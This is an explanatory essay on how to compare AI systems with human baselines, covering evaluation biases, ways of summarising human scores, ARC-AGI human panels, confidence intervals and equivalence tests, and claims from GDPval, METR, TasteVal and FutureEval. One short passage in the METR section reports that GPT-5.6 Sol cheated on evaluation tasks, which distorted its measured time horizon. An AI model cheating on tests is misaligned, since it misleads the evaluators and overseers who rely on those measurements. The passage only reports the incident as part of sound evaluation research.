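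One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 views of it, because human vision takes in roughly ten images a second, and the brain replays memories during sleep. Buckner suggests that it would be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples than as one. This narrows the gap but may not close it. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in a lifetime.

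Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two further ways to underrate a machine. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a failure shows a lack of ability when something else caused it. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

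It can be hard to tell which demands are auxiliary. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. If researchers could explain away every failure like this, no test could show that a machine lacks an ability. To avoid this problem, they can remove the suspected obstacle, here by giving the models a tool for counting, and run the test again.

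*Mechanistic chauvinism* means denying that a machine has an ability because it doesn't work the way people do. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add, provided the method works on new numbers. The text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA without any images also used an unfamiliar method, but objecting to that method isn't chauvinism, because it would be useless on a patient's film.

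All these biases favour people over machines. A supplier has a reason to favour the machine, and can make its product look good by comparing it with tired, rushed or inexperienced readers on small screens. In both cases, evaluators should measure how well suitable people perform under stated conditions instead of assuming it.

### Average, majority or best of the group

Once the people have taken the test, someone has to turn their answers into one figure. Suppose nine people each have a 60% chance of solving any item, independently of one another. Their average score is 60%. A majority of them, at least five, will solve 73% of the items. The share that at least two of them solve is

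1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 99.6%

where 0.4⁹ is the chance that nobody solves an item and the last term is the chance that exactly one person does. An AI system that scores 70% on this test is better than the average person, slightly worse than the majority and far below the "at least two" figure, although all three come from the same nine people.

The "at least two" figure also depends on group size. With three people instead of nine, it would be 65%. Picking the best individual has a similar problem. On a test of 100 items, the top scorer of the nine equally able people would get about 67% on average, purely by luck.

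Real items differ in difficulty, which changes the results again. In the second column below, each person has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the items and a 30% chance on the rest.

| Human score | Equally hard items | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 60% |
| Majority of nine | 73% | 55% |
| At least two of nine | 99.6% | 90% |

The majority now does worse than the average person, because on the hard items it nearly always outvotes the few who are right. People's mistakes aren't independent either, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a study of puzzles in which people work out a rule from a few examples, participants who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong answer.

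*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes working out what percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as attention and memory. Scoring above the median on all ten is harder than matching an ordinary person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half.

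The hospital should use the average, because one doctor looks at each film. If two doctors normally read every film and discuss their disagreements, it should use the score of those pairs. For tests of chemical and biological capabilities, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers also have to give a reason if they summarise the human results with a measure other than the mean or the one they used for the AI.

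### The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, shows how much the choice of summary can matter. In each task, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reproduces the public leaderboard from February 2026, which listed a "Human Panel" at 100%, the best AI system at 72.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%.

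The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 results from how the tasks were selected, and no individual achieved it. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how 407 members of the public tried candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions. A task could go forward only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries, and each task in the evaluation sets was eventually completed by at least two people. This selection left out the tasks that would have lowered the human score. The leaderboard's note, "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it", is easy to misread as meaning that about 400 people attempted each task, when only 2 to 10 did.

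Some very hard tasks could have passed this filter by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will succeed.

Average human performance was much lower than 100%, but the published figures differ.

| Human success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts averaged task by task, after selection |
| 66% | All attempted test grids, in the results given after selection |
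| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at test grids, including those in tasks that were later dropped |
| 60% | Average on the semi-private set, which the leaderboard uses |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the same semi-private set |

ARC Prize (2025) listed both the 60% and the 100% figures in a table when it launched the benchmark. The lowest figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to a chart in the technical report, an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 semi-private tasks. The post divides this by the 9 or 10 people who attempted a typical task, according to ARC Prize, and gets 48% to 53%. It attributes the 75% to the large public training set, which contains many easy tasks.

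The estimate depends on the number of attempts, and the technical report suggests that 9 or 10 may be too high. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 each. The average would be 60%, as ARC Prize stated, if the semi-private tasks had 8 attempts each, and 66% if they had 7.3. The semi-private tasks may have had more attempts than the rest, so 53% remains possible, but 60% fits the records at least as well.

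ARC Prize has since released its human data for the public tasks, which allows a more direct check. The evaluation sets were balanced so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Dividing solutions by attempts on the 120 public evaluation tasks should therefore give nearly the right figure for the semi-private ones, with no need to guess how many people tried each task.

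The system that scored 72.9% had passed the average participant by February 2026, whichever of these averages for the semi-private set is used. GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead if the average was 53% and behind if it was 60%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* treats the gap to 100% as a sign of substantial headroom. People have shown that the tasks are solvable, so the headroom is real, but that doesn't mean a typical person would beat the system.

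#### Did the participants try their hardest?

Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. As the LessWrong post points out, a fixed session with a bonus per solution rewards people for skipping hard tasks. Someone who spent ten more minutes on a hard task for an even chance of solving it would earn $2.50 on average. In the same time, they could try about four new tasks and earn about $12 at the overall success rate of 62%.

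The records give mixed evidence on whether people gave up quickly. A task counted as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds, so skipping it soon after that would have counted as a failure. But most people worked through the tasks in order. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and the median successful attempt 2.2, so people can't have given up immediately on most of the tasks they failed. The averages are probably a fair measure of how well members of the public do when working quickly, but an underestimate of what the same people could do with an hour and a good reason to persist.

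#### The same pattern in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 also has a human score of 100%, again because at least two people beat every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and how many finished each of the 25 public games. These counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%, on games that ARC Prize made easier than the private ones. All 10 people who played one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another, though most of those 14 completed at least six of its nine levels.

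An AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize divides the human number of moves by the system's number and squares the result. It first used the second-best player on each level as the human standard, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. If five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 moves and an AI system takes 40, the system scores 39% against the second-best player and 56% against the median.

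According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this median covers only the people who completed the level. In one game, 2 of 14 people finished the last level, so the median for that level is based on those two people.

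## Working out how certain the result is

Suppose the hospital tests product A on its 1,000 films and the product is right on 900. Another 1,000 films from the same archive would probably have given a slightly different score. The hospital needs to know how large that difference could be before it pays extra for a product that scored 2 points higher than a rival.

### Where the variation comes from

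| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the test contains | Another draw of films would include more faint pneumonias | More films |
| Chance in the system's output | A report mentions a faint patch on one run but not the next | More runs per film, or more films |
| Which people took part | Five other radiologists might have found more | More radiologists |
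| Who graded | Another grader would have failed the same report | More graders |

The usual margin of error covers only the first two rows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models grade 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, then worked out how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty of the average score. Differences involving the graders accounted for 73% of the variance. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, differences between the questions accounted for about 80%.

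In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that left out variation between graders and prompts were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test items makes this problem worse, because the reported margin of error shrinks even though the choice of grader may have shifted the score.

### The standard error of a score

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a score and the score the product would get on an endless supply of similar films. For a share of right answers p on n films, it is

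SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, here from 88.1% to 91.9%. If the hospital repeated the whole test many times with new films, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true accuracy. The hospital would need four times as many films to halve the margin.

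### Two products on the same films

Product B scores 88%, with a standard error of 1.03 points. If the two products had been tested on separate sets of films, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.95² + 1.03²), or 1.4 points. The difference would then be 2 points, give or take 2.7, so product B could be better.

But both products read the same films, and most of those films don't help to separate them:

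| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Only the 80 films that one product got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If b and c are the two counts, 50 and 30, the standard error of the paired difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 0.89 points

The interval now runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so product A is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. Precision improves because the same items tend to be hard for different systems, which means that much of the chance variation from item selection affects both scores equally.

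A buyer can't do this calculation from two published averages, because b and c can't be worked out from them. This is another practical reason to release results item by item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes. When those results aren't available, a buyer can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For product A, that would give 0.95 points, close to the 0.89 from the full table.

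If a system's answers vary from run to run, averaging several runs narrows the interval further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for a single unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless evaluators want to study the model at that setting. The runs would agree, but the model's scores would differ more between questions. For example, it could become right every time on a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and wrong every time on one it used to get right 40% of the time.

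### Five radiologists

Now suppose that five radiologists also read all 1,000 films. They average 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between them. The interval for radiologists in general is

88 ± 2.78 × 4 / √5 ≈ 88 ± 5 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five people give only a rough idea of how much radiologists vary. If the hospital pooled all 5,000 answers as though one person had given them, the margin would be only 0.9 points. That margin might be right for these five radiologists, but it would be far too small for radiologists in general.

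Having each radiologist read more films would hardly reduce the margin, because most of the spread comes from lasting differences between the radiologists. Even with a million films each, the margin would be about 4.8 points. If the spread stayed the same, the hospital's earlier plan of eight radiologists reading 250 films each would bring the margin down to about 4 points, with 2,000 readings instead of 5,000.

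Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers who took part. They use data from five radiologists and 114 patients to show how to plan a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a new study would need 170 patients with six radiologists or 213 with five, and 2,000 patients would be too few with three.

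The same approach suits studies of people working with AI. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for instance, treated both its readers and its cases as samples from larger groups.

Tests of agents have a similar problem when they use only a few harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from a leaderboard with only two or three harnesses per benchmark. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences. The figure was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with its harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the figure for models by at most about 0.10. A buyer choosing among finished systems can therefore trust these rankings much more than a developer choosing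 a model to build on.

### These films or all such films

If product A gives the same answer every time it reads a film, its accuracy on these 1,000 films is 90%, with no margin of error. The margin of 1.9 points applies when that result is used to estimate its accuracy on other films like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on the test items *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on similar items *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the test items matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. The hospital will use the product on future patients, so it needs generalized accuracy.

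Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary of the report shows that on GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave margins of error that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its margins were valid for generalized accuracy, but evaluators could narrow them by running each question several times, and narrow them further with a *generalized linear mixed model*.

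In its simplest form, a mixed model works like this:

1. The evaluator records whether each system got each item right on each run.
2. The model calculates the chance of a right answer from the system's ability and the item's difficulty, using the one-parameter formula from item response theory.
3. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and estimates the width of that curve together with the systems' abilities. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities) with random ones (the difficulties).
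4. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the chance of a right answer over the whole bell curve.

For example, a system with an ability of 3.4 has a 97% chance of being right on an item of average difficulty (0 on this scale). If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 90%, because hard items lower the average more than easy items raise it.

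A mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. Their results varied more between questions on the table task than on the logic task, but were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and from repeating runs on the logic task.

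The estimates of difficulty can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different things may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may be wrong.

#### Is the mixed model worth the trouble?

The simple average assumes only that the items are a random sample and unrelated to one another. The basic mixed model also assumes that the items' difficulties follow a bell curve and that a single level of ability describes each system. If nearly all the hospital's films were either obvious or almost impossible, a bell curve would fit them badly. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and NIST claims narrower margins only for a model that fits the data. No statistical model can make up for films that don't represent the hospital's patients.

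Researchers disagree about whether mixed models suit small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers them hard to fit to small datasets and prefers simpler methods. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend a Bayesian version of the mixed model even when there are fewer than 20 results per group. This version uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, most strongly for groups with little data.

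Pooling helps when the groups are similar. But if the product misses many pneumonias in one small group of patients, pooling could make it look safer for that group than it is. The hospital should therefore show the raw counts beside any pooled estimate. The paired interval is enough for comparing two products on 1,000 films. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement reports that simple tests and the Bayesian model found similar differences even in a more complicated comparison of two language models across several subjects.

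### Related items

The standard error formula assumes that each film adds separate information. Suppose the 1,000 films come from 500 patients, with two films each, and the results for a patient's two films have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then √1.5 times as large, which widens the margin for product A from 1.9 to 2.3 points. If the product always got both of a patient's films right or both wrong, the test would be no more precise than one with 500 films.

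The effect can be much larger when many items belong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large in results from Anthropic's models. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages. A *clustered* standard error accounts for the grouping by treating the passage, or in the hospital's case the patient, as the unit drawn at random.

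### Small tests

The hospital has 1,000 films, but only 100 of them show whether the product misses pneumonias. Suppose that product A, at its lower cut-off, finds 96 of those 100. The ordinary formula gives an interval from 92.2% to 99.8%. It uses the *normal approximation*, which treats chance errors as following a bell curve. The approximation works poorly in small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If the product found all 100, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no further test could find a miss.

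Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 96 out of 100 runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the product meets the hospital's 95% requirement. With only 100 pneumonias, the product would have to find every one for the whole interval to lie above 95%.

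Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and measures how much the score changes. It can't create variety that a small test lacks, and Arawjo strongly advises against using it on tests with fewer than 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong results, Arawjo's simulations favoured the Bonett–Price interval, a small adjustment to the ordinary paired formula.

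### How many films are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The hospital should calculate it before anyone reads a film. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of items needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the paired differences on individual items.

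For products A and B, v is about 0.08. With 1,000 films, the hospital would have had only a 61% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, so it was somewhat lucky to find one. It would need about 1,560 films for 80% power.

Miller calculates with the same formula that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and therefore argues that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. But the calculation mistakenly sets v to 1/9. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, v should be 1/12, and about 730 questions would be enough. However, the example also assumes that the models' answers involve no randomness, and a test would need more questions if they did.

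The requirement on missed pneumonias is much more demanding. If product A really finds 97% of pneumonias, the hospital would need roughly 810 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the figure is above 95%, but it has 100. It could collect more cases from earlier years, accept a lower standard of proof, or keep a radiologist checking the unflagged films while results build up.

### Testing many products at once

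The hospital's comparison of A and B gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the products were equally accurate. Evaluators usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But if the hospital tests five equally accurate products and compares all ten pairs, there is about a 29% chance that at least one difference will look significant.

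*Holm's procedure* keeps that chance below 5%. The smallest of the ten p-values has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, and the hospital stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Product A's lead over product B would no longer count as significant, because even the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits a buyer drawing up a shortlist for further testing.

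*evalci* (2026), a free statistics program, applies either correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user might prefer not to report. The number of comparisons can grow quickly. Eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 possible comparisons. An evaluator who names one main comparison in advance can avoid most of this correction.

### When a test finds no difference

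Product A's 90% is not significantly different from the radiologists' 88%, but the margin on that difference is about 5 points, so the product could be anywhere from 3 points worse than radiologists in general to 7 points better. The result would not support a supplier's claim that the product is "equivalent to radiologists". A smaller study would have a wider margin and be less likely to find a difference, so treating a non-significant result as proof of equality would reward weak tests.

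Luettgau and colleagues allow two estimates to be treated as equivalent when their Bayesian intervals overlap completely. This rule has the same weakness, because a test with very few items can give almost any two systems wide, overlapping intervals.

To test for equivalence, the hospital first has to choose a *margin*, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. The usual version uses a 90% interval, because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. For products A and B, this interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the hospital can conclude that they are equivalent if the margin is 4 points, but not if it is 3. If it chose the margin after seeing the result, it could get whichever answer it preferred. With a margin of 4, product A would be both significantly better than product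 B and equivalent to it, meaning that the difference is probably real but too small to matter.

If the hospital only needs to know that the product is not much worse than radiologists, it can run a *noninferiority* test, which uses only the lower end of the interval. With a margin of 2 points, product A would fail, because it could be 3 points worse. The hospital would not have shown that the product beats radiologists, or even that it is nearly as good.

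*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. The method also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check whether it finds a difference anyway. The hospital could do the same check with two runs of the report-writing product.

Showing equivalence often takes more data than people expect. If two products are equally accurate and disagree as often as A and B do, the hospital would need about 760 films for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. For a margin of 1 point, it would need almost 6,900.

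## Judging claims that AI matches or exceeds people

Suppose the supplier advertises that its product reads X-rays "at the level of a radiologist". The hospital can't tell what that means until it knows how the supplier compared the two. Researchers have compared AI with people by asking experts which work they prefer, timing people on tasks, measuring how efficiently each makes progress, waiting to see who was right, and counting crashes. Headlines may call all of these results "human level", although they measure different things.

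### GDPval: which work do experts prefer?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

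Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This result reflects AI in 2025, and the models tested have since had much stronger successors.

A score that counts ties as successes can exceed 50% even when the model loses to professionals more often than it beats them. If graders preferred the model's work in 40% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 45% and called the rest ties, the score would be 55%.

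Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If there were no ties and the disagreements were random mistakes, each expert would pick the better work about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). A model whose work was better on only 20% of tasks would then win about 31% of comparisons. Like errors in reference answers, such mistakes narrow the measured gap between a weaker model and people. Some graders may also have guessed which work came from AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

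The researchers had other experts re-examine GPT-5's losses to see how bad they were. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic.

GDPval tests separate tasks and includes all the necessary context in each request. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length and left it to work out what was missing. It was 90 times as fast as the professionals, but much of that advantage disappears once someone has to check its work. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so if the expert redid the other 61% of tasks, the average time would fall only to about 360 minutes.

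In the study, experts judged the best model's work on well-specified tasks to be at least as good as a professional's almost half the time. This doesn't show that the model could do almost half of a professional's job.

### METR's time horizon: how long are the tasks AI can complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results. The curve can be written as

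P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the item's difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and k is 1. It would succeed on 67% of tasks that take people one hour and 33% of tasks that take them four hours. It would reach 80% only on tasks that take them half an hour or less. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, which could be a few minutes.

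#### Where the human times are thin

METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that this average leaves out failed attempts, and that METR had to estimate the time for tasks nobody completed. If two people finish a task in three hours and three others are still stuck after six, the recorded time is three hours, although most of the five would need more than six.

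Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the horizons of old and new models by the same factor. But if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

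The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

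#### Models beyond the longest tasks

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on a few results and on the shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

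Cheating made the problem worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert lists three possible horizons:

| How METR scores runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11 hours |
| Leaves them out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

METR now relies less on a single number. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, before its release, on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It used the results as part of its evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

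According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

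A horizon supports the claim that an agent completes about half of the tasks, within the tested range, that take skilled people a certain amount of time. It can't show that the agent is as reliable as those people, because METR's human times don't include a human success rate.

### TasteVal: who makes better use of experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested one kind of judgement, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. They wrote eight AI research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. People and AI models described the experiments they wanted, and a separate AI agent, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code without knowing whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single graphics chip and last up to 120 hours.

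The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the best human attempt takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard. If each expert tried one problem, this was typically the best of three people rather than the best of all 24. The method still favours people, because it compares their best attempt with the model's average over six runs.

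The interval accounts for differences between problems and between the model's runs but not for the choice of experts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The experts and Opus 5.5 had equal chip time but different resources overall. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The model had a time limit but no limit on how much text it could generate, while the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that a model with an expert's budget could do substantially better.

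The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. It may also exaggerate the model's disadvantage, since the experts it was compared with had seen their scores.

How fast AI seems to be improving depends greatly on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. The strongest human attempts also handled chance better. The experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated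 an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in the 540 AI solutions they classified or in any of the experts' solutions. The results therefore support a claim about how efficiently AI experiments on a given problem, but they don't show whether AI can choose worthwhile problems or invent new methods.

Another test of research taste gave the opposite result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and measured how often their preferences matched those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for the model's score is about 10 points, so the 17-point gap is probably real. But because the researchers' preferences were the answer key, the test could hardly show that a model had better judgement than they did. TasteVal avoids that limit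 by scoring what the experiments achieve.

### FutureEval: who predicts events better?

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest called FutureEval in which people and AI bots give probabilities for future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasters respond, which rules out contamination. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't be picked just for being lucky on the shared questions.

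Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then calculated a head-to-head score, which is negative if the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
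| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either team could have been about 6 points better. Calling the result a statistical tie is reasonable if that means only that the test couldn't show which team was better. Metaculus had warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

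The spring result is stronger evidence that the teams were close, even though the gap was wider than in summer. Its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With a 5-point margin, the bots would have passed a noninferiority test in spring and failed it in summer.

The verdict also depends on how Metaculus combines the results. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The professionals would have won easily by win rate, the measure GDPval uses.

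Choosing the ten best bots improved AI's result considerably. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places. The evidence supports the claim that a group of the best bots now forecasts about as well as a group of professionals, at least on questions resolved within a few months. It is weaker evidence that any one bot can replace a professional.

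The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark to compare AI models with another group of elite human forecasters, and reaches a similar conclusion.

### Waymo: how often do driverless cars crash?

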